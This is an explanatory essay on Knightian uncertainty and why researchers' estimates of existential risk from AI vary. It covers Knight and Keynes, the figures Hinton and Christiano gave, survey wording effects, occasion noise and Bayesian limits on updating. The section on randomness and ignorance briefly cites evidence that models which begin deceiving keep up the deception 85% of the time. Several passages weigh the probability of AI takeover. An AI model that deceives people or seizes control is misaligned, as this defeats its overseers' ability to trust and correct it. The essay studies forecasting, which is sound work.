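# Knightian uncertainty and fluctuating estimates of existential risk from AI

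## What does a probability of AI catastrophe claim, and what is Knightian uncertainty?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many give their estimate as a percentage, informally called p(doom), and often add that it is rough or that they might give a different one tomorrow. Others think the matter is too uncertain for ordinary probability. They describe it as a case of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty for which no well-grounded probability is available.

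Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, gave a typical answer in July 2025. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Nicholas Thompson asked whether he saw roughly a 20% chance of "something catastrophic" befalling humanity within two decades. Hinton more or less agreed, adding that such numbers "are all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate them. When Thompson raised the possibility that this meant the death of 20% of people, Hinton clarified that he meant a 20% chance that everyone dies.

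Within a few sentences, the event had changed from "something catastrophic" to the death of every human being, but the probability had stayed the same. In another interview, reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton put the chance that AI systems take control at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess".

### A degree of belief about one event

Hinton's 20% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, assigns one such number to every claim and requires the numbers to obey the laws of probability (Hill 2018, *Decision under Uncertainty*).

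A credence differs from a frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gives the example of champagne bottles bursting. A nearly constant proportion of any producer's bottles burst, so the producer can count the breakages and add them to his costs. That proportion is a fact about the bottles, but there is no comparable set of cases in which to count how often AI kills everyone. Hinton's figure is therefore evidence of what he believed in July 2025, and is evidence about AI only so far as his judgement is good.

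Comparing his credence with someone else's requires knowing what each of them is predicting. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", which leaves readers to decide what is similar. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive, permanently powerless, under the rule of machines. Anyone consistent must therefore give it at least as high a probability as extinction, and a much higher one if they think such survival likely. Two people who say 5% and 20% may expect the same future but be using different definitions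 of doom.

The time horizon can matter just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated the probability of a catastrophe involving AI in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Such an event would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives this event a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these estimates is 125 times the lowest, though all six are for the same event. Each is also conditional on a pace of progress, so to get one overall figure for a given year, a forecaster would have to weight the scenarios by how likely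 each is.

Finally, a probability of catastrophe may or may not take into account future efforts to prevent it. Knight observed that anyone who acts to change the future has to infer both what would happen without their action and what difference it will make. Someone might expect a 40% chance of catastrophe if nobody does any more work on safety, but also expect people to do that work and remove three quarters of the danger. That person could truthfully give either 40% or 10% as the probability of catastrophe. Neither Thompson nor Hinton specified which kind of estimate he meant.

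### Risk and uncertainty in Knight and Keynes

Knight was trying to explain business profit. He argued that if firms could price every hazard as they price bursting bottles, competition would turn the hazards into ordinary costs and leave no profit. So he needed an account of the hazards that firms cannot price, and he developed it by distinguishing three ways of arriving at a probability.

Knight distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is calculation, which works for a perfect die, and the second is collecting records, as we do for fires in buildings because their probability can't be calculated. The third is an "estimate", which Knight illustrated with a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. That decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to tabulate. Knight reserved the word "risk" for hazards where we know, by calculation or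 from records, how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases. He called the rest "uncertainty".

A reference class is the set of past cases from which forecasters take the frequency of an event. In these terms, Knight's uncertainty is the lack of a good reference class. Knight wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so forecasters can always form some class if they are loose enough about what counts as similar. For AI, they could use past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or encounters between species of very unequal intelligence, many of which went badly for the less intelligent one. These classes give quite different frequencies, and forecasters cannot tell from the records alone which one AI belongs to.

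Knight also described another kind of class, made up of one person's past judgements on all kinds of questions. Hinton's would include at least his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, which he admitted in the 2025 interview was wrong by about a factor of three. One wrong prediction about medical imaging gives little basis for correcting a forecast about extinction.

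Knight still did not expect people to give up numbers. The manufacturer forms an estimate, then estimates how far to trust it, and expresses the result as a fraction, a number of successes in a number of trials. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that fraction as an objective probability. But he also held that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to what a person does, because the person will act on the fraction either way. Measurement helps when someone can pool many cases, as an insurer does. He added that few decisions are isolated, except one that stakes a person's whole fortune or life.

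An existential catastrophe looks like the extreme case of that exception. Critics who cite Knight against p(doom) can find support in his book for the claim that the figure has no objective standing, but much less for the claim that nobody should act on it.

John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper 20 years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

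People still have to act, and Keynes thought they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future and that prevailing opinion about future prospects is correct, and they copy the average judgement of everyone else. He expected views formed this way to undergo "sudden and violent changes", because their foundation is so flimsy. He was writing about investors, but his argument could also apply to other people.

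### Which face comes up, and what is on the faces

People often confuse Knight's distinction with the one between randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the latter with the problem of estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its faces. One has a star and two are blank.

Part of your difficulty is that you do not know which face will land upwards. That is randomness, or in the technical vocabulary aleatoric uncertainty, and studying the die will not remove it. The other part is that you do not know what is on the three hidden faces. That is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and you could cure it by picking up the die and looking. If the hidden faces are all blank, the chance of a star is one in six. If they all carry stars, it is four in six. Probability theory handles the roll perfectly well once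 you know the faces, but it cannot tell you what is on them. (Lohn goes on to build separate measures of belief and plausibility from this example.)

Most real questions involve both randomness and ignorance. Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so randomness can account for much of what remains unknown, even though attackers still invent new methods. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about existential risk from AI comes from ignorance. He cites evidence that models which have begun to deceive keep up the deception 85% of the time. That figure describes something like randomness, but we still don't know when a model would start to deceive anyone or how society would respond.

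The boundary is less firm than the example of the die suggests. Knight pointed out that if nature obeys strict laws, identical dice thrown identically will land the same way, so a throw seems random only because we don't know its exact circumstances. He himself believed that games of chance involve real indeterminacy. The practical question is whether people could learn more before they have to decide, and they could learn a good deal more about AI.

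### Three things called Knightian

Writers now apply the word "Knightian" to at least three predicaments, and a question can involve one of them without the others.

Sometimes they mean that there are no frequencies to draw on. Hill describes economists' stock example of two urns that hold only black and white balls. You have counted the balls in one urn and know that exactly half are black, but you know nothing about the mixture in the other. Economists often call the uncertainty about the uncounted urn Knightian, although everybody agrees on how a draw works and what might come out.

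Keynes's copper price has the opposite problem, because there are plenty of past prices but no agreed model of how demand, mining and politics will combine over 20 years. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says such uncertainty can arise when the parts of a system may interact in ways that nobody can know beforehand, or when the factors at work may be too numerous and too hard to identify.

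There are also outcomes that nobody has conceived. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) imagines someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023. Even after considering every science they knew or could imagine, that person would very likely miss computer science. Knight also allowed for occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Sunstein prefers to call this "ignorance", and reserves "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

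A forecast of AI catastrophe has all of these problems at once. There is no past case, researchers dispute the mechanism, and some possible outcomes, good as well as bad, may not have occurred to anyone. These problems can't all be solved the same way. Sunstein remarks that over time ignorance may turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk. For human extinction, that last step would have to come from better theory, because people can never have a record of human extinctions to consult.

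### Model error, or no number at all

A researcher who has thought hard about AI usually has some model of how events will unfold. The inside view is the estimate based on that model alone. The all-things-considered estimate also accounts for model error, track records and other people's views.

Suppose a researcher's model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. She thinks the model is 60% likely to be broadly right, and if it is wrong she would fall back on a figure of 20%, perhaps taken from a reference class or from colleagues she respects. Her all-things-considered estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%. If her fallback had also been 90%, admitting that the model might be wrong would not have changed her estimate. As a commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out, doubting one's model lowers the estimate only if one has a separate reason to feel reassured.

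Ngo uses "Knightian uncertainty" for the gaps and flaws in a model that one cannot account for directly. He thinks one can still estimate how large they are from how long one has thought about the topic and how many successful predictions one has made, rather than from the model's content. His example is a person who cannot imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate. That person might still give cooperation a credence of 10%, 20% or 30%, because imagination is a poor guide here. Ngo treats disagreement with other people as a separate issue, so even his corrected figure may not be an all-things-considered estimate. Another commenter would have preferred the term "model error", because Ngo was quantifying this uncertainty like any other. Ngo conceded that "Knightian" suggests something irreducible, but kept it as a label for what stops the two sides from talking to each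 other.

For Sunstein, a case is Knightian when people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could certainly be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on it. Much of the argument over p(doom) depends on which of these two meanings the speakers have in mind.

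Sunstein allows for degrees of Knightian uncertainty. People may know only that a probability lies within certain bounds, and he says that bounds as wide as 1% and 99% are close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Hinton used the same two numbers in an interview reported by Fortune, where he said that the probability of an AI takeover was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. He then gave his own estimate of 10% to 20%. Someone who uses the term as Ngo does would ask whether Hinton's narrower range already allowed for the flaws in his model. Someone who uses it as Sunstein does, and who thinks AI takeover is a pure case of it, would say that Hinton had no basis for narrowing the wider range.

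## Why does the same researcher give different numbers on different days?

Hinton described his figures as gut feelings, and gut feelings change. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has described how much his own estimates vary. In April 2023 he published a list of probabilities in a post, *My views on "doom"*, to clear up confusion about how likely he thought a really bad outcome from AI was. He warned that he gives different numbers on different days. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next, and 33% the day after, usually without having considered new evidence in between. He asked readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures".

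Rounding to one significant figure would turn 46% into 50%. Half a significant figure has no standard meaning, but it could mean allowing only two steps for each factor of ten, so the possible answers are roughly 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. On that scale 20%, 22% and 46%, which all appear in Christiano's list, round to 30%.

His 50, 66 and 33 are illustrative, not a record of what he believed on particular days, and he didn't say which question they answer. If a researcher gives a p(doom) of 33% in one interview and 66% in another, they may have learned something in between. The interviewers may have asked about different events, or about the same event in different words. Or the researcher may have answered the same question differently at different times with no new evidence, which is called occasion noise.

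### Different questions

Christiano gave several answers because "a really bad outcome" covers several questions. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his list of answers, including the breakdown of the main figures.

| Event | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
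| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other ways |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. The figures for takeover (22%) and mass death (20%) overlap, because in some futures AI takes over and most people die. Adding the two figures would count those futures twice. The 46% includes futures with a takeover, mass death or both, each counted once, as well as futures that people ruin in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia or driving themselves crazy.

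Suppose one journalist asks Christiano in March how likely AI is to kill most people, and another asks him in September how likely it is to wreck the future. He could answer 20% and then 46% from the same list, and a newspaper could report that his estimate of the risk had more than doubled since March. One reader of the post was confused in a similar way. They had thought Christiano's number for the 46% event was closer to 20% than to 50%, and their own was 80–90%.

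The number also depends on the conditions assumed. Christiano's 22% takes into account realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. In the discussion under the post, he said he might put the chance at 50% if nobody made any policy effort. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for a takeover by systems that humans build, so it should be compared with his 15%. If people never made any effort, he would put the chance of an eventual takeover at more like 80–90%, though he thought it was seriously unclear what "no effort" meant. His figures for AI takeover in this one discussion ranged from 15% to 90%, and nearly all of the difference came from changes in the question.

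Comparing different people's estimates can lead to the same mistake. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams also thought that regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his unconditional figure would be 40%, lower than Irving's.

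### New evidence

AI has changed enormously since April 2023, and one would expect an attentive researcher's estimates to have changed too. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September 2026 he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The word "now" suggests that he had really changed his view.

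But it's hard to say which of his 2023 numbers it would update. The ten-year periods in his list start when powerful AI arrives, whereas "the very near term" starts now. Someone who came to expect powerful AI sooner could become far more worried about the next few years without changing any figure in the list.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. The survey asked for the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and 89 people's answers could be matched from before and after. The median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event and 70% afterwards.

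Much of the shift probably came from what the audience heard, though hearing an argument is different from learning a new fact about the world. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, since Soares co-wrote both the survey report and the book. Everyone in the comparison had attended the event, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway. Measuring that would require a second group who answered twice and heard nothing in between.

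### Different wording

The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer, even when the event, the date and the conditions stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute reported an extreme case in 2023, in which its researchers asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

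The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Which one a person believes determines whether they must count extinction among the serious dangers of the century or can reasonably ignore it.

The two versions differed in both answer format and examples, so we can't tell from the two medians how much each difference contributed. Either could plausibly matter. A percentage box encourages people to enter a whole number between 1 and 99, and someone who wanted to answer 1 in 15 million would have to type something like 0.0000067%. A list of freak accidents could lead people to think of extinction as another one.

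One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which reported the results of a forecasting tournament, saw very strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to numbers people have just seen. The commenter thought anchoring could distort both answers, and wondered whether experts gave high estimates of extinction from AI because they were asked for percentages. Other readers of the announcement expected the effect to be smaller for experts, and smaller still for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But one of them noted that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller in these groups and still be very large. Even if switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, the risk would appear far lower.

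The format probably matters less to someone like Christiano, because a person who thinks a ruined future is about 50% likely can easily say so in either format. Answers can shift most among people with very low estimates or no settled view.

AI researchers have also answered versions of the same question whose wordings differ much less. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), one of four surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, questioned 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The typical answer was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI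 could destroy humanity*. The 100-year limit excludes later catastrophes, so either the researchers thought that any catastrophe would come within the century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of more than 10%. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad it would be for humans if machines reached human level in every area. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. This is odd, because assuming that such machines arrive should, if anything, make an AI catastrophe look more likely.

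In September 2026, AI Impacts published its latest survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if many researchers say 5% and many say 10%, a few extra pessimists can double the median. The two surveys also sampled different groups, so the change doesn't show that any individual became more worried. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

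When AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three versions of the 2024 extinction question, the mean was 18.2%, almost exactly the same as for the general version alone. So the other two wordings can't have made much difference on average, a reassuring contrast with the public's answers about lightning and extinction.

The survey's answers about timing were less consistent than its answers about extinction. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation only by 2098. Yet a machine that can do every task can surely do the tasks that make up an occupation. The gap was wider in 2023, when the two dates were 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and framing may explain part of it. The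 answers about extinction might look consistent only because nobody has tried wordings of that question that differ as much as these two do.

### Occasion noise

How much should we expect a researcher's answer to change if the question has exactly the same wording and the researcher has learned nothing new?

The psychologists Edward Vul and Hal Pashler published an experiment on this in 2008. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages for answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess at each one. Some people gave it immediately, and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with methods registered in advance. Both studies measured accuracy by the mean squared error, which takes the distance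 between each guess and the truth in percentage points, squares it, and averages the results.

| Experiment | Second guess | People | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
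| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the average of a person's two guesses is more accurate than either guess. The second guesses were worse than the first, so people hadn't looked up the answers in between. Averaging helps because part of the error in each guess is random, and random errors partly cancel.

The improvement is modest, though. In the best case, averaging cut the squared error from 542 to 447, so the typical miss shrank from about 23 points to about 21. Averaging would have halved the squared error if the errors in the two guesses had been equally large and unrelated. It reduced it by only 8% to 18% compared with the first guess, because people repeated most of their first error in the second guess.

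We can also use these figures to calculate how far apart the two guesses were, because the squared gap equals twice the sum of their squared errors, minus four times the squared error of their average. For the people whom Steegen and colleagues tested three weeks apart, the typical gap is about 18 or 19 points, and for Vul and Pashler's it is about 23. Christiano's imaginary answers jump by 16 points and then by 33. So his swings are roughly as large as those of ordinary people who guess twice at the number of airports. However, the experimenters had told those people to give a different answer the second time, which must have widened the gap.

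It's less clear whether waiting between guesses helps. Vul and Pashler found that averaging two guesses improved on the first by more when people had waited three weeks. Steegen and colleagues found that waiting made almost no difference to that improvement. It did make a difference when they compared the average with the second guess, but Vul and Pashler's data had shown no significant difference there.

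### Bias, information and noise

An estimate that moves isn't necessarily a bad one. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses two fair coins and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither coin should say 25% every time. One who sees the first coin should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. The second forecaster's answers vary from round to round because that forecaster knows more.

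Now suppose that the forecaster also sees a third coin, which has nothing to do with the result, and wrongly takes the two visible coins to be the two that count. The forecaster says 100% if both show heads and 0% otherwise. The average answer is still 25%, so the forecaster isn't biased, but the variance of the answers is 0.1875, three times the 0.0625 for the forecaster who saw only the first coin. A third of that variance is information, because it follows the actual result, and the remaining 0.125 is noise. Finally, a forecaster who believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased. They will say 36% when they see nothing, and their answers will be too high on average however many rounds they play.

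Satopää and colleagues applied the same division to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast the answers to hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. In the model, a hidden variable determines whether each event happens, and each forecaster sees an imperfect version of it. Information measures how closely the forecaster's version tracks the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise is the rest of the variation in the forecaster's version, and it has no upper limit. Bias measures how far the forecaster's version is too high or too low on average.

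To test their method, the researchers simulated forecasters who resembled the untrained people in the tournament, with a bias of 0.50, information of 0.20 and noise of 1.00. Their impressions therefore contained five times as much noise as information. The simulated events happened 21% of the time, but the model implies that the median forecast would be about 37%, and that around a third of all forecasts would fall below 6% or above 81%.

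Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams, and putting the top 2% of forecasters together as superforecasters all improved forecasts in the real tournament. Most of the benefit in each case came from reducing noise, even though the training included advice on avoiding biases.

Noise in this model includes much more than occasion noise, because it covers any variation that doesn't follow the outcome, including random differences between forecasters. The researchers could tell the components apart because the tournament had hundreds of questions with known answers. They say that separating noise from bias is "difficult, arguably impossible" for forecasts of a single event, and existential catastrophe is a single event. A person can still measure their own occasion noise, but not their bias, by answering the same question repeatedly, without waiting for the outcome.

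Researchers have done little of this for AI risk. The Harvard audience answered twice, but with an evening of argument in between. Language models allow a cleaner experiment because they can answer the same question again with no memory of their first answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' extinction question five times each and averaged each model's answers. Averaging removes some of the noise in a model's answers, but neither this procedure nor the experiments on airports and Serbia can show how much a human researcher's answer would vary.

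### Averaging over days

The simplest way to describe Christiano's swings is to suppose that he has a stable credence underneath them:

report = stable credence + noise

The noise differs from day to day and averages zero in the long run. If a researcher reports 33%, 50% and 66% on three days, the best estimate of the stable credence is their mean, about 50%. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 13.5 points if those three days are treated as the whole pattern, or 16.5 if they are treated as a sample from a longer run of days. Both figures are similar to the noise in a single guess that you can calculate from the three-week experiments, which is about 13 points for Steegen and colleagues' students and 16 for Vul and Pashler's participants.

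Averaging reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the number of reports. If Christiano wrote down an answer on nine independent days, the standard deviation of the mean would be 13.5 divided by 3, or about 4.5 points. One reader of his post similarly suggested that he report his mean, his typical range, or both. A statement such as "about 50%, and usually between 33% and 66%" would be more useful than a single day's estimate.

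But answers from nine days in a row might not be independent. He might remember yesterday's answer, or one piece of bad news might leave him gloomy all week. If the noise on any two days had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the nine-day mean would be about 10 points instead of 4.5, and even averaging a thousand days wouldn't bring it below 9.5. Nine answers spread over a year would be better, but he would also learn new things about AI during that year.

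The model also works badly for low probabilities. Someone with a stable credence of 2% can't give an answer that is 13.5 points too low. Suppose such a person says 0.1%, 1% and 10% on three days. The ordinary mean is 3.7%, almost all of which comes from the highest answer. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 1%. The two methods agree for Christiano's three numbers because they are spread evenly around 50%.

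Averaging can't remove a bias that all the reports share. If the evidence Christiano has seen supports 30%, but he gives too much weight to vivid stories of takeover every time he thinks about it, his average will settle at 50% and look more and more precise. Averaging his answers with those of colleagues who grew up on the same stories won't remove the bias either. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, compared ways of combining forecasts from different people and found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of the information people had.

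More basically, the stable credence may not exist. Christiano called his numbers an "imprecise quantification of my belief that changes from day to day", which could mean either that his belief changes or that only the number he attaches to it does. Satopää and colleagues mention possible sources of noise that fit each reading. Memory and inference are noisy, so a person may reach a different view on Tuesday than on Monday. People also find it hard to translate a vague hunch into a probability, so the same hunch may become 33% one day and 50% the next.

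Steegen and colleagues describe a third possibility, that a person's knowledge is a distribution of possible answers and each guess is a draw from it. The average of many guesses would then be an estimate of the distribution's centre, not of a number the person had believed all along.

These ideas are partly testable. If Christiano's estimates were a stable credence plus independent noise, his average for one month should be close to his average for the next, provided he learned nothing important in between. This should hold even if he gave odds one month and percentages the other. The public's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 averaged 5% when people gave percentages and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. Noise around a stable credence can't explain a gap that large, and it is more likely that many respondents had no number in mind until they were asked.

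## How far can an estimate swing and still be coherent?

Suppose a researcher does have a credence in catastrophe, but it changes from day to day. It is rational to change your mind when you learn something. But Bayesianism limits how much you can expect your credence to change, and a p(doom) that keeps going from 50% to 66% to 33% is hard to reconcile with those limits.

### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

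Imagine that you are about to learn whether a new AI model passes a safety test, and you think it 70% likely to pass. If it passes, your credence in catastrophe will be 10%, and if it fails, 40%. Your credence today must then be

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

A catastrophe would come either after a pass or after a fail, so its probability is the sum of those two cases. The probability of each case is the probability of the test result multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given that result. And if you respond to the result as you now think you should, the 10% and the 40% are also the credences you might hold tomorrow. The sum works in the same way for any number of possible results:

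credence now = sum of (probability of each result × credence after that result)

A coherent believer's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, which mathematicians call the martingale property. If you said 10% today while expecting a test to leave you at 19% on average, you would be ignoring information you already have.

A large rise must therefore be unlikely. Suppose your credence is 1%, and let q be the probability that it will ever reach 10%. If you froze your credence when it first reached 10%, the possible final credences would still have to average 1%. The futures in which it reached 10% would contribute at least q × 10% to that average, and the others couldn't contribute less than zero. So q × 10% is at most 1%, and q is at most 10%. In general, a credence p has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times p.

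In an essay on predictable updating, Joe Carlsmith (2023), a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this bound to people who dismiss AI risk. His example was an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million (and later called even that too generous). Since 1% is 50,000 times higher, someone who starts at Thorstad's number should give themselves at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If seeing a sufficiently impressive model would move them to 1%, they must now think it extremely unlikely that anyone will build one.

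Carlsmith also considered people who say they will keep their estimate below one in a thousand until they see a paper in *Nature*. If such a paper is 10% likely to appear and would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. The bound applies equally to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

### Updates you can see coming

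A coherent person can predict which way their credence will probably move, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Carlsmith's essay gives an example using GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote it. Suppose you are 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your present credence should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. You are 80% sure that your credence will go up, but it would rise by only 8 points if GPT-6 is scary smart and fall by 32 if it isn't, so the expected change is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32, which is zero.

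You can even think it likely that you will become more confident in something you believe is false. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Most waterfalls are small, and you think there is only a 10% chance that this one would kill you. Your credence in dying is therefore 8%, and you are 80% sure that it will rise to 10% after a mile, when you see no sign.

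Some sceptical views of AI have this structure. A person might think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it will carry a small risk of killing everyone, and that nobody will be able to rule this out until shortly before it arrives. That person should expect to grow more worried as the technology approaches, and relieved once it has proved safe. But the passenger in the boat goes only from 8% to 10% after passing the place where the sign should have been, and the missing sign couldn't explain a rise to 50%.

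Carlsmith suspected that much of his own growing worry was a mistake of this kind. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he tried the new ones in early 2023. That April he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, though a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something of the sort. He had already accepted the evidence intellectually, but it changed his gut feeling only when he saw it.

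He used GPT-6 again to show what this does to an estimate. Before the model is released, a person might put the chance of doom at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then it comes out, just as smart as they expected, and frightens them into saying 50%. Someone could exploit this person with a bet (if we ignore the problem of collecting on doom). The person would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell a $30 ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, because they think it will be worth $20. When the time comes, they value it at $50.

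The martingale property applies to people who trust how their later selves will reason, so expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a reason to be more afraid now. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think so today. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, because that self will have seen more of what AI turned out to be like.

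### A budget for changing your mind

The limit on large rises is little help in judging someone whose credence keeps going up and down but never ends up far from where it started. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a more suitable rule in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by adding up the squares of every change in a person's credence. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent believer, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

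The proof needs only the martingale property. Let p be your credence now and p′ your credence after the next piece of evidence, so that E[p′] = p. The expected squared change in credence, E[(p′ − p)²], then equals E[p′²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − E[p′ − p′²], which also equals E[p′²] − p² because E[p′] = p. Summing over the steps extends the result to any length of time.

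In the game with two fair coins from the previous section, a forecaster who watches the coins land one at a time starts with a credence of 25% in two heads.

| Coins | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Head, tail | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tail, head | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tail, tail | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. In half of the cases, the forecaster moves more than that and is still coherent.

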